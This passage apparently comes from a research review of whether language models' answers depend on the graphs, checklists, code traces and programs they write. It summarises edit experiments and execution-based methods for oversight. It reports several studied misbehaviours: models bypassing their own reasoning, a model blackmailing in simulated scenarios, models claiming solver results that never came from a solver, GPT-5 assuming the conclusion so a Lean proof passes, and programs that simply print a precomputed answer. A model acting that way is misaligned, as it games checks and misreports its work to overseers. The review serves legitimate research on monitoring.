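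Always answering no would be right about 80% of the time, so Sun and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of true yes cases that the model finds). With the graph, Qwen3-32B's F1 score rose from 32.7 to 48.3, but its accuracy barely changed, from 78.4% to 78.2%.

The main change was that the model answered yes more often. Recall nearly doubled, from 34% to 66%, while precision rose only from 32% to 38%. Sun and colleagues write that their method substantially reduced false positives, but these figures imply that false positives rose from about 73 to about 106 for every 100 cases where the correct answer was yes.

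The baseline prompt told the model to "just answer" yes or no. Any written reasoning might have improved on that, so the experiment doesn't show whether a graph is better than free chain-of-thought.

The graph also leaves out the hardest part of the task. It records which variables are correlated but not which ones cause others, so the model has to work out the causal directions afterwards. An overseer could use the graph to check that the model copied the statements correctly, but would learn little about how the model reached its causal conclusion.

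### Letting the graph vote

Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Audit*, let a program compute some of the answers. The questions ask whether a change in one thing makes another more or less likely, and there is no passage to consult. The method again has four stages:

1. The model identifies the cause and the outcome in the question.
2. Starting from the cause, it proposes effects, then effects of those effects, up to four links out. At each stage it keeps the two that seem most likely to lead to the outcome.
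3. A program finds chains from cause to outcome, and the model audits every link by judging whether changing the first item would really change the second. Chains with low scores are dropped.
4. The remaining chains vote.

Each link either raises or lowers the next item, written as +1 or −1, and multiplying these signs gives the direction of the whole chain. A chain's weight is the product of its links' audit scores, with a penalty for links that the model added only to connect a near-match to the outcome. If W⁺ is the total weight for "more", W⁻ the total for "less" and n the number of chains, the graph's confidence is

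C = |W⁺ − W⁻| / (W⁺ + W⁻) × log(1 + n)

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Three equally weighted chains that split two to one give a confidence of about 0.46. If C is above a set threshold, the graph's answer stands. Otherwise, the model reads the chains and gives its own answer, which wins if the two disagree. The answer therefore depends on the graph by construction only when the graph is confident.

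Lan and colleagues tested three small models on 200 medical questions, 212 science questions and 100 general ones. The table gives accuracy with chain-of-thought, then with Causal-Audit:

| Model | Medical | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% → 67.0% | 50.0% → 67.9% | 77.0% → 79.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.0% → 74.5% | 37.7% → 65.1% | 81.0% → 87.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 52.5% → 81.5% | 54.7% → 60.4% | 69.0% → 79.0% |

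These are the best results from multiple attempts, and some of the baselines are suspiciously low. With only two possible answers, guessing would score about 50%, but Mistral scored 31.1% when it answered the science questions directly. Reversing all its answers would have scored 68.9% and beaten Causal-Audit. The largest gains may be partly due to a model misinterpreting the baseline prompt. Llama answered 66.0% of the medical questions correctly without writing any reasoning, only one point less than with the graph.

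The method's showcase example reaches the right answer through a faulty graph. The question is whether having no new fatigue or muscle aches makes Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, more or less likely. The correct answer is "less", which gets the votes of two of the three chains. In one of these two chains, the absence of symptoms lowers the patient's overall health, and better health raises the probability of Chagas disease. Both links are backwards, but their signs multiply to give the right direction. In the other, the absence of symptoms increases the risk factors for the disease, these make infection more likely, and a higher probability of infection makes Chagas disease less likely.

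The audit prompt tells the model to reject any link it is unsure about, but these links scored about 0.9 to 1.0. A doctor could spot the errors quickly because each link is written out separately. But if she corrected only one of the two backwards links in the first chain, that chain would switch its vote to the wrong answer.

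## Does the answer depend on the structure the model wrote?

Only an editing experiment can show whether a structure mediates the answer, and Somov and colleagues ran one with 12 open models on four tasks. The models' answers often agreed with the structures they had written, but when the researchers edited those structures, many answers didn't change to match. In some of these cases, the model bypassed the structure. Others may be due to poor arithmetic, unreadable output or the model reasonably relying on the input instead of a false edit. The headline scores don't distinguish between these causes.

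### Two routes from input to answer

The model reads the input X and writes the structure M, then writes the answer Y with both X and M in its context. X can therefore affect Y through M or directly, and the direct path makes bypass possible.

An ordinary response doesn't show which route the model took, so experimenters keep X fixed and set the structure M themselves. In causal notation, this is do(M = m*), where m* is the edited structure and "do" means that someone imposed the value.

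*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies the standard terms to written reasoning. The direct effect is how much the answer changes when the problem changes and the reasoning stays fixed. The indirect effect is how much it changes when the reasoning changes and the problem stays fixed:

IE = E[Y₀₀ − Y₀₁]

Here Y₀₀ is the outcome with the original problem and reasoning, Y₀₁ is the outcome with the original problem but altered reasoning, and E is the average over problems.

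A model's input can affect its answer both directly and through the reasoning the model writes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measures these two effects in free chain-of-thought when the prompt hints at an answer. A hint placed in metadata mostly affected the answer directly. When the hint was given as black squares, more of its effect generally passed through the reasoning. Results from one kind of input may therefore not apply to another.

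### Editing a rubric

An edit to the structure is most informative when the experimenter knows what answer it should produce. Somov and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which a fixed rule, which they call C, turns the structure into the answer, such as addition for a rubric.

Suppose a rubric has four items worth 2, 2, 1 and 3 points, and the model marks them true, true, false and true. C gives 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. The experimenter then changes the last item to false and leaves the student's answer unchanged, so C gives 4. The model has followed the edit if it now answers 4 and ignored it if it still answers 7.

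The researchers used two kinds of edit:

- **Correction:** if the model's structure contained a mistake, they replaced it with the reference version.
- **Counterfactual:** if the model's structure was right, they changed it so that it implied a different answer.

They then put the edited structure in the model's reply, as though the model had just written it, and had the model continue with only the answer.

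The first score is the share of answers that fit the model's own structure before any edit:

F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m̂ᵢ) = ŷᵢ]

N is the number of questions, m̂ᵢ is the structure the model wrote for question i, and ŷᵢ is the model's answer. 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. "ID" stands for "in-distribution", which here means that nobody has changed anything.

The stricter score also requires the answer to fit after the edit:

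F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m̂ᵢ) = ŷᵢ and C(mᵢ*) = ŷᵢ*]

Here mᵢ* is the edited structure and ŷᵢ* is the model's new answer. The gap, Δ = F_ID − F_Strong, is the share of questions on which the model's answer fitted its own structure but not the edited one. In the rubric example, a model that answers 7 and then 4 counts towards both scores, while one that answers 7 both times counts only towards F_ID and so widens the gap. F_OOD is the share of new answers that fit the edited structure, whether or not the first answer fitted the original structure.

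In one published example, Qwen3-8B graded a student's explanation of why silicon's fifth electron is much harder to remove than its fourth. The prompt made each of eight items worth one point. The model marked seven items true and gave a score of 7. When the researchers changed one of those seven to false, the model gave a 6.

A second example shows how a model can follow an edit and still fail F_Strong, the combined test. The model marked four items true but gave a grade of 6. After the researchers substituted a corrected list with two true items, it correctly answered 2. It failed the test because its first grade didn't match its own list. Somov and colleagues describe that first list as supporting a 6, but under the prompt's rule it adds up to 4.

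### Results on four tasks

The last column gives the average gap across the 12 models:

| Task | What the model writes | What the edit changes | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading chemistry answers) | Checklist of true-or-false items | Items on the checklist | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC (checking factual claims) | Yes-or-no answers to questions about the claim | Those answers | 0.24 |
| TabFact (checking statements against a table) | A formal query to run on the table | Columns or operators in the query | 0.07 |
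| CRUXEval (predicting what a short program returns) | A trace of the variables' values, line by line | A value in the trace | 0.24 |

The small gap on TabFact is misleading. Most models' answers rarely agreed with their own queries even before the edits, so the edits could not reduce agreement much.

Results also differed widely between models. Each cell below gives F_ID, then F_OOD, then F_Strong:

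| Model | RiceChem | AVeriTeC | TabFact | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.92 / 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.21 | 0.48 / 0.22 / 0.16 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.76 / 0.72 / 0.55 | 0.87 / 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.22 / 0.46 / 0.15 | 0.46 / 0.34 / 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 / 0.71 / 0.52 | 0.72 / 0.41 / 0.31 | 0.28 / 0.49 / 0.19 | 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 / 0.77 / 0.64 | 0.81 / 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.47 / 0.64 / 0.35 | 0.60 / 0.47 / 0.43 |
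| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 / 0.83 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.66 / 0.77 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.16 / 0.15 |

The largest drop is on code traces. Answers from Qwen3-235B, the biggest model in the test, were consistent with its own trace 74% of the time but with the edited trace only 16% of the time. Somov and colleagues think that models good at code work out the answer from the program itself instead of the trace. Size alone doesn't explain the drop, since Llama 3.1 70B's rate fell much less, from 60% to 47%.

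Models also tended to follow counterfactual edits more often than corrections. This is a drawback for an overseer, who would mostly be fixing mistakes. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and in the Falcon models. The two rates were closest on AVeriTeC, and the results on TabFact varied by model.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because the corrections were made on questions that were probably harder for the model. It had written faulty structures for those questions, whereas it had handled the questions used for counterfactual edits well. The edits can also differ in size. In the two published grading examples, the correction changed two items and the counterfactual edit changed one.

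### Slips or bypass

A model that never bypasses its structure can still produce a gap if it applies the rule unreliably. Suppose it adds up a rubric correctly with probability a, and its slips are independent. Then F_ID is a. F_Strong requires two correct sums, so it is a², and the gap is

Δ = a − a²

If a is 0.7, the gap is 0.21, which is larger than the average on RiceChem.

Comparing F_ID with F_OOD is more informative, since each requires only one correct sum. On RiceChem, Qwen3-235B scored 0.83 on both. Two independent attempts at that rate would both succeed about 69% of the time, close to its F_Strong of 0.70. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-8B gave answers that matched the edited checklist more often than their own. For these three models, the gap on RiceChem is not evidence of bypass. Qwen3-4B is a better candidate for bypass, since its score fell from 0.92 on F_ID to 0.74 on F_OOD.

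Slips are a poor explanation for Qwen3-235B's fall from 0.74 to 0.16 on code traces. Some drops on AVeriTeC are also too large to dismiss, such as Qwen3-14B's from 0.86 to 0.57.

The wrong answers would help to settle this. In the rubric example, a model that answers 7 after the edit has kept its old grade, while one that answers 5 has probably tried to add up the new list and failed. F_Strong counts both as the same failure.

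The test conditions also made slips more likely. The model had to answer immediately after the edited structure, without reasoning in between. Somov and colleagues turned off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode to make the comparison with other models fair. On AVeriTeC, a "yes" can count for or against a claim, and the instructions don't state how the yes-or-no answers combine into a verdict, so the model has to work that out from examples.

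Some failures may be replies in which the scoring program couldn't find a verdict. Under the most forceful version of the prompt, Qwen3-235B's accuracy on AVeriTeC was 0.00, though it had only two verdicts to choose from. A scoring problem is more likely than the model choosing the wrong verdict every time, since it would have to know the right one to do that. The same problem may have lowered this model's scores with the standard prompt.

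Senatorov and colleagues report a clearer case of a model bypassing the structure it wrote. When they changed the meaning of the arithmetic symbols in familiar word problems, Qwen3-4B often built the right graph for the new problem but gave the answer to the original one.

### When ignoring an edit is reasonable

A counterfactual edit makes the structure inaccurate. In the grading example, the researchers marked the item for the link between potential energy and ionization energy as false, even though the student had explained that link. A model that rereads the student's answer and still awards a 7 has graded it correctly.

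Code traces raise the same difficulty. In one published example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives an intermediate value of 4 and an output of 8. The researchers changed the 4 in the trace to 7, after which a model using the trace would be expected to answer 14. A model that answers 8 has bypassed the trace, but it has also run the program correctly.

Whether this is good behaviour depends on why the structure changed. Suppose the overseer from the Varga example has found the birth certificate from Linz and rewritten the triples. She wants the model to follow her edit even though the passage still gives Szeged as the birthplace. If a faulty program had made the same change, she would want the model to follow the passage instead. The triples look identical in both cases, so the prompt has to state which source takes priority.

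Somov and colleagues tested prompts that told the model to follow the structure. A detailed version warned that someone might have altered the structure and told the model to follow it wherever it conflicted with the input. The strongest version told the model to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, even against common sense. They conclude that such instructions help little and inconsistently. With the strongest prompt, Qwen3-8B's F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on RiceChem but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell on RiceChem and rose on AVeriTeC.

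The larger models make that conclusion look too pessimistic for fact-checking. These are their F_Strong scores on AVeriTeC:

| Model | Standard prompt | Detailed prompt | Strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

These models could follow many of the edits they had ignored, and the standard prompt had not told them that an edit was possible. Part of the original gap therefore reflects an unclear instruction. However, the stronger instruction lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the task from 0.72 to 0.58.

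Instructions to put the trace first made almost no difference to Qwen3-235B on code traces. Its F_Strong was 0.15 with the standard prompt and 0.14 with the strongest. Since the model kept departing from the trace despite these instructions, it is unlikely to have done so because it was unsure which source to trust. An overseer who tried to steer this model by editing its code traces would usually fail.

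### Training a model to follow edits

Somov and colleagues also trained two models to follow edited structures. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make one more likely than the other. The preferred response followed the edited structure, and the rejected one kept the answer implied by the input.

The table gives F_ID, then F_Strong, before and after training:

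| Model and task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, RiceChem | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.86 / 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B, AVeriTeC | 0.72 / 0.31 | 0.93 / 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, TabFact | 0.28 / 0.19 | 0.33 / 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, CRUXEval | 0.55 / 0.30 | 0.60 / 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RiceChem | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.31 / 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AVeriTeC | 0.51 / 0.26 | 0.50 / 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TabFact | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.18 |
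| Llama 3.1 8B, CRUXEval | 0.32 / 0.22 | 0.41 / 0.34 |

The training raised F_Strong in seven of the eight cases, but it did less to close the gap. On RiceChem, Qwen3-8B's gap was 0.11 before training and 0.13 afterwards. Its answers matched both its own checklists and the edited ones more often, as one would expect if it had mainly become better at adding up the items. Llama's improvement on code traces is uncertain, because its score varied a lot between training runs when the model did not follow the output format.

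Qwen3-8B's scores on AVeriTeC, 0.93 and 0.29, are identical to those in an older set of results for the untrained model. The apparent rise in F_ID may therefore come from a change in the test and not from the training.

### Handing the decision to a program

In another experiment, the model wrote the structure and passed it to a program that applied C. For a chemistry answer, the model filled in the checklist and copied the true-or-false values into a request to the program, which added them up. After the checklist values were edited, the model passed the test if it copied the edited values into the request.

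This removed most of the gap, leaving less than 0.03 in most of the cases Somov and colleagues measured. The exceptions were mainly small models that couldn't copy the list reliably. On RiceChem, the gap was still 0.26 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon3-3B.

Somov and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the gap came from difficulty in applying the rule, not from bypass. But the program removes both problems, because it does the addition and gives the answer in place of the model, so the improvement can't show how much each contributed. On code traces, they interpret the improvement as a sign that the program had blocked a shortcut.

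Passing the test with a program shows that the model copied the list it was given, but not how it filled in its original list. A model could choose a grade of 7 first, mark seven items true to match, and copy the list perfectly. The program would return a 7, and the checklist would appear to have determined the grade.

The program also exposed a problem that didn't require any edits. These are the average accuracies across the 12 models:

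| Task | Model gives the answer | Program computes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| TabFact | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| CRUXEval | 0.40 | 0.30 |

On TabFact, models answered about half the questions correctly, but running their queries gave the right answer to little more than a quarter. Many of the correct answers probably didn't come from the queries. Some of the gap may be due to queries that the program couldn't read, but Falcon3-7B's drop in accuracy from 0.56 to 0.20 fits its low F_ID on this task, where its answers agreed with its queries only 22% of the time.

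### What an edit shows about the original answer

An edit test measures how a model responds to a changed structure, but the overseer wants to know whether the model used the original one. A model that didn't use the original may still change its answer after an edit, and a model that did use it may not.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared text edits with changes to a model's internal activity. Each question required two to six look-ups in a list of facts about invented names, and the model wrote each result on a numbered line. For every step, they prepared a second version of the facts in which that step led to a different name and a different final answer.

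They then tested each step in two ways. In the text edit, they replaced the name in the model's reasoning and let the model continue. In the internal test, they left the name unchanged but copied in the model's internal activity from a run in which it wrote the other name. A step passed only if the answer changed to the one they had predicted.

With Qwen3-4B, text edits produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time and the internal change 76.9% of the time. Copying the same activity into a random position produced it 11.3% of the time. When only one of the two tests worked on a step, it was the text edit in 111 cases and the internal change in 14. The gap between their success rates was largest on the easiest questions, at 20.2 percentage points for two look-ups and 6.6 for six.

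Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model depends on its steps. A changed word stays in the context, so the model can pick it up later even if it made little use of the original word. But the internal test may understate dependence. It altered activity at only one layer, and it cut off some of that activity when the two names had different lengths. Even when applied to the underlying fact in the prompt, the method produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time. The true figure for these steps could lie between the two results.

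Both results are well above Qwen3-4B's F_OOD of 0.22 on code traces. Because the names were invented, the model had no remembered facts to rely on. It could also work through the remaining look-ups in writing after each edit, whereas in the test by Somov and colleagues it had to give the final answer immediately.

Edits can also make a model seem less dependent on its reasoning than it is. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied simulated situations in which a model's free chain-of-thought could lead it to blackmail someone. They inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt. Some were handwritten or came from other responses. They got others by rerunning the model from the insertion point until it produced a sentence with the right meaning.

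Macar and colleagues found that sentences inserted into the model's reasoning from outside had little effect on its final decision. These sentences often fitted badly with the surrounding reasoning, and the model ignored or soon reversed them. Sentences the model had produced itself in context had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail.

Flipping a checklist item also gives the model text it was unlikely to write after reading that student's answer. A fairer test might run the model many times on the same student answer and check whether the grade changes when the model itself marks an item differently. This would work best on borderline items, since a model may never mark an obvious item both ways.

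### The same edits on prose and on structures

None of this establishes that a model depends more on a committed structure than on free chain-of-thought. Testing that would require making the same edits to both, using the same model and questions. Senatorov and colleagues applied the before-and-after test to graphs from prompted and trained models, but not to prose.

One obstacle is that prose rarely comes with a rule like C. *RFEval* (2026) proposes a two-part test, similar to F_Strong, for free-form reasoning. The response must be consistent with itself before and after researchers insert contrary reasoning, and the insertion must change either the position taken in the reasoning or the final answer. Any such change satisfies the second part, whereas F_Strong requires one particular answer, so scores on the two tests can't be compared.

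*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., 2023) comes closest to a direct comparison. It tested an early Claude model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. The model reasoned either in free chain-of-thought or in labelled pairs of sub-questions and answers. In one version of the paired format, the model wrote all the pairs in a single pass while it could see the original question. In another, it answered each sub-question in a separate context, without seeing the original question, and then combined the results.

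The researchers had a model insert a mistake into one step, regenerated the steps after it, and then asked for the answer. In a separate test, the user suggested a wrong answer in the prompt.

| Measure | Free chain-of-thought | Pairs in one context | Pairs in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more reliance) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
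| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The first row favours structure, because an inserted mistake changed the answer about three times as often when the reasoning was in pairs as when it was in prose. But the model rewrote the later steps after each mistake, and prose gives it more room to correct the error, which may partly explain the difference.

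The other rows are less encouraging for pairs written in a single context. The model needed hardly more of the pairs to reach its answer than it did of ordinary prose. It was also more easily swayed by a user's wrong suggestion, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw it mention the suggestion in its reasoning. Separate contexts did better on every measure, probably because the model couldn't see the original question, or the suggestion that came with it, while answering the sub-questions. In a single context it could see both, and labelling its reasoning as sub-questions and answers didn't stop it from answering directly from the input.

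The test covered only one model, from 2023, and counted any change of answer, with no prediction of what the new answer should be. No study appears to have made the same edits to prose and to triples, checklists or graphs, with the expected new answer set in advance. For the Varga question, such a study would replace Szeged with Linz and Hungary with Austria, once in a paragraph of reasoning and once in a set of triples, then compare how often the model answered "Austria" in each case.

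## What changes when a program computes the answer from the structure?

When a program computes the answer from the structure, the model can't bypass the structure, because the program's output is the answer. An overseer no longer needs to edit the structure to test whether the answer depends on it. She still has to find out whether the structure fits the question and how the model chose what to put in it.

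### Running a small graph

Senatorov and colleagues use this problem in their prompt: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, so how many did she sell altogether? An operation node in their format can add, subtract, multiply, divide, raise to a power or take a remainder. A graph for the problem could have four nodes:

| Node | What the model writes | What the program computes |
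|---|---|---|
| april_clips | Constant: 48 | 48 |
| two | Constant: 2 | 2 |
| may_clips | Divide april_clips by two | 48 ÷ 2 = 24 |
| total_clips | Add april_clips and may_clips | 48 + 24 = 72 |

The program works down the list and returns the value of the last node. The model never writes 24 or 72. If an overseer changes 48 to 50, the program returns 75. If the model had written "multiply" in the third node by mistake, the program would still have run without an error and returned 144.

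### Where the idea came from

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022), an early attempt to tie answers to written steps, used no program. It split each reasoning step between two language models. The first was given the question and picked sentences from the source by number. The second was given only those sentences and wrote a conclusion from them. On the Varga passage, the first model would pick sentences 2 and 3, and the second would write that Varga was born in southern Hungary. Since the second model wasn't given the question, it couldn't jump to an answer. But it could still draw a false conclusion, and Creswell and Shanahan guarantee valid reasoning only on the assumption that it doesn't.

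In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), a model translated the question into code, and ordinary software ran the code to get the answer. *Logic-LM* (2023) split the work on logic problems in the same way, but its reasoning is faithful only if the model has formulated the problem correctly.

### Training small models to write graphs

Senatorov and colleagues trained four small models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Falcon3 3B and Qwen3-4B. In the first stage, each model learned to imitate example graphs. GPT-4o wrote the arithmetic graphs, and the researchers ran each one to check that it gave the known answer. They also required the last node to be an operation, because otherwise a graph could end with the right answer as a constant, and the earlier steps would not affect it.

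The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 graphs for each problem, a program scored them, and training made the better ones more likely. For arithmetic, the score had three parts:

- **Form:** 2 points for a well-formed graph, −2 otherwise.
- **Result:** 3 points if running the graph gave the right answer, 1 if it came within 10%, 0.5 if it came within 20%, and a penalty for anything worse.
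- **Overlap:** a point for each value that also appeared in the reference graph.

The overlap points were meant to discourage shortcuts that reach the right answer through the wrong steps. Removing them made no clear difference to Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the one dataset where the researchers tried it. For proofs, the program instead compared the facts and steps in the model's graph with those in a reference proof.

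There were five datasets. GSM8K+ consists of school word problems in which the arithmetic symbols have new meanings. iGSM contains computer-generated problems full of irrelevant quantities, and MATH contains problems from high-school competitions. Entailment and ProofWriter require proofs, the first from science facts and the second from invented facts and rules.

Each cell below gives the average accuracy of the four models, then the average length of their output in tokens:

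| Dataset | Prose, imitation only | Prose, reinforcement only | Graphs, imitation only | Graphs, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K+ | 0.24 / 362 | 0.08 / 438 | 0.33 / 361 | 0.35 / 356 |
| iGSM | 0.49 / 195 | 0.32 / 853 | 0.47 / 578 | 0.59 / 251 |
| MATH | 0.40 / 250 | 0.61 / 545 | 0.14 / 759 | 0.19 / 407 |
| Entailment | 0.04 / 487 | 0.00 / 539 | 0.09 / 491 | 0.13 / 312 |
| ProofWriter | 0.48 / 521 | 0.10 / 600 | 0.48 / 191 | 0.61 / 174 |

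Training on graphs in both stages gave the highest accuracy on every dataset except MATH. But no model went through both stages with prose, so the last column has no exact prose counterpart. On the two proof datasets, an answer counted as correct only if the whole proof matched the reference, whereas reinforcement learning on prose had rewarded only the final answer and the format. The scores from that training are therefore weak evidence about how well prose works on proofs.

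The two imitation columns are a fairer comparison, and they show a less consistent advantage for graphs. Graphs did better on GSM8K+ and Entailment, about the same on iGSM and ProofWriter, and much worse on MATH. Part of their lead on GSM8K+ probably comes from the executor, which did the unfamiliar arithmetic for the graph models, while the prose models did their own.

How much graphs shorten the output also depends on the comparison. On iGSM, Qwen3-4B wrote 233 tokens with graphs and 1,423 after reinforcement learning on prose, about six times as many. But models trained to imitate short prose solutions wrote less than the graph models on both iGSM and MATH.

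### The failure on MATH

On MATH, graphs scored 0.19, below reinforcement learning on prose (0.61) and even below models trained to answer without written reasoning (0.26).

Senatorov and colleagues offer memorised test questions as a partial explanation. A model that remembers a solution in prose may be unable to turn it into a graph. To look for memorisation, they measured how confidently a model predicted the text of each problem, with and without another problem from the same dataset shown first. An extra example normally raises a model's confidence, so they treated a drop as a sign of memorisation. Confidence dropped on 46% of MATH problems for Qwen3-4B and 15% for Pythia-1.4B, an older model whose training data predates the dataset.

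The differences between models only partly support this. Gemma showed the least sign of memorisation (26%) and lost the least by using graphs. But Falcon3 showed the most (71%) and still lost less than Qwen3-4B (0.44 against 0.55).

The format may be a bigger obstacle. To find x in 3x + 5 = 20, a graph can subtract 5 from 20 and divide by 3, but the model has to rearrange the equation before it can write those nodes. In prose, it can write out the algebra as it goes. The reference graphs show that six operations are enough to compute the answers, but they don't show that a small model can find the right operations without writing out its work first.

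### When the model also writes an answer

In a separate experiment, Senatorov and colleagues had the models write their own answer after the graph. The researchers could then compare this answer with the one from running the graph. They added rewards for a correct written answer and for one that matched the graph's result.

They also edited the graphs and calculated F_Strong, the share of questions on which the written answer fits the graph both before and after an edit. Each cell gives the result for prompting alone, then after imitation, then after both stages:

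| Dataset | Gap between the two accuracies, in points | F_Strong |
|---|---|---|
| iGSM | 21.1 → 1.0 → 0.2 | 2.1% → 44.0% → 48.2% |
| MATH | 25.2 → 1.7 → 0.4 | 1.7% → 21.4% → 40.2% |
| ProofWriter | 14.3 → 11.8 → 3.5 | 28.8% → 49.4% → 52.4% |
| GSM8K+ | 12.1 → 28.4 → 31.9 | 0% → 0% → 0% |

On MATH, the gap in accuracy between Qwen3-4B's written answers and its graphs shrank mainly because the written answers got much worse. Before training, the written answers were right 89.1% of the time and the graphs 13.7% of the time. After both training stages, the figures were 29.8% and 29.4%.

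Two methods can be equally accurate and still give different answers to individual questions. Those last two figures are less than half a point apart, but Qwen3-4B's written answer matched the answer computed from its own graph on only 69% of MATH questions.

After training, F_Strong scores were well above those from prompting alone on iGSM, MATH and ProofWriter, but stayed at zero on GSM8K+. The iGSM figures should be read with caution because they can't all cover the same questions. Llama's answers reportedly matched its graph 97.7% of the time before an edit and 65.7% afterwards. If both figures covered the same questions, at least 63.4% of answers would have matched both times, but the reported F_Strong is 50.3%.

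### GSM8K+ and the two routes to an answer

Senatorov and colleagues made GSM8K+ from GSM8K, a public set of word problems that all four models showed signs of having memorised. They kept each problem's wording and graph but gave the four arithmetic symbols new meanings in the prompt.

Suppose that in the clips problem, "add" means the ordinary sum minus 2, and "divide" means subtracting the second number from the first. May's sales become 48 − 2 = 46, and the total is 48 + 46 − 2 = 92. The graph has the same four nodes as before. An executor that applies the new rules returns 92, while a model that reproduces the memorized answer to the original problem would output 72.

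After both stages of training, Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right new value 44.29% of the time. The answer the model wrote after the graph matched the new value only 0.20% of the time, or on about 3 of the 1,409 test questions, and matched the original problem's answer 42.0% of the time.

This is direct evidence of two routes to an answer. In an edit test, researchers have to infer the model's route from how it reacts to text it didn't write. Here nobody altered the response, and it contained two answers that couldn't both come from applying the prompt's rules to the graph. The executor got one by applying those rules, so the model reached the other, which was the answer to the old problem, in some different way.

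Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model was recalling memorised answers. They did not test whether it instead read its own graph and did ordinary arithmetic on it, which also gives 72. In that case, it would have used the graph and ignored only the new rules. Changing 48 to 50 in the graph would help to separate the two explanations, since a model doing ordinary arithmetic on the graph would write 75 and a model reciting from memory would still write 72.

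The 44.29% figure has a similar weakness. The new problem has the same graph as the old one, so a model could write the correct graph without using the new definitions.

Training also removed Qwen3-4B's ability to answer some GSM8K+ questions in writing. Before training, with only two worked examples in the prompt, its written answers were right on 21.2% of the questions, about twice as often as its graphs. Perhaps the untrained model worked through the strange arithmetic in words, while the trained one went straight from the graph to an answer. Whatever the cause, an overseer who wants an answer that follows from the graph should use the executor's answer instead of the model's.

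### What execution guarantees

If the program runs, its result is guaranteed to follow from the structure by the executor's rules, but the overseer has to check that it did run. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, describes models that reported conclusions as if a solver had produced them. When the researchers ran the code, the solver's result was that the text neither supported nor contradicted the claim.

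A program can run even when the structure misrepresents the problem. On GSM8K+, wrong operations or formulas caused 72% to 87% of the failures, depending on the model, while invalid graphs caused only 2% to 7%, so most of the bad graphs still ran. For this reason, *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), which covers translating logic problems into code, separately reports the share of programs that run and the share of those that give the right answer.

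A formal proof has the same weakness. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. The software checks whether the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions came from the problem.

Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating when a model wrote the translation and the proof together. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't find a proof. The researchers then had the models write the translation first and told them to leave it unchanged while writing the proof. GPT-5 added assumptions at the proof stage 107 times over three runs of each problem. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, it had assumed the conclusion, and the proof then passed. It usually did this after an honest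 attempt had failed.

An ordinary program can catch such additions by comparing the two versions, but it can't catch a bad translation in the first version, where DeepSeek-R1's errors tended to be. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the change in its written reasoning, but a language model checking the translation missed it.

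### Programs written around a finished answer

Execution also does not guarantee that the model chose the structure's contents by analysing the problem. The model might have worked out the answer first and then written a program to return it. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,000 responses from three reasoning models. The tasks were scheduling meetings, planning visits to friends, solving logic grids and stacking blocks. The prompt told the models to write a program to find the solution and not to solve the problem themselves.

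They usually tried to solve it anyway. In 85% of responses, the free chain-of-thought tested or ruled out possible solutions, and in 77% those passages stated a complete answer before the program began. Most of the programs then searched for a solution from scratch, but 163 of the 1,791 that ran (9%) took at least part of the answer from the earlier reasoning. Some of these fixed a few decisions in advance, others arranged the search to reach the chosen answer, and 47 just printed the answer.

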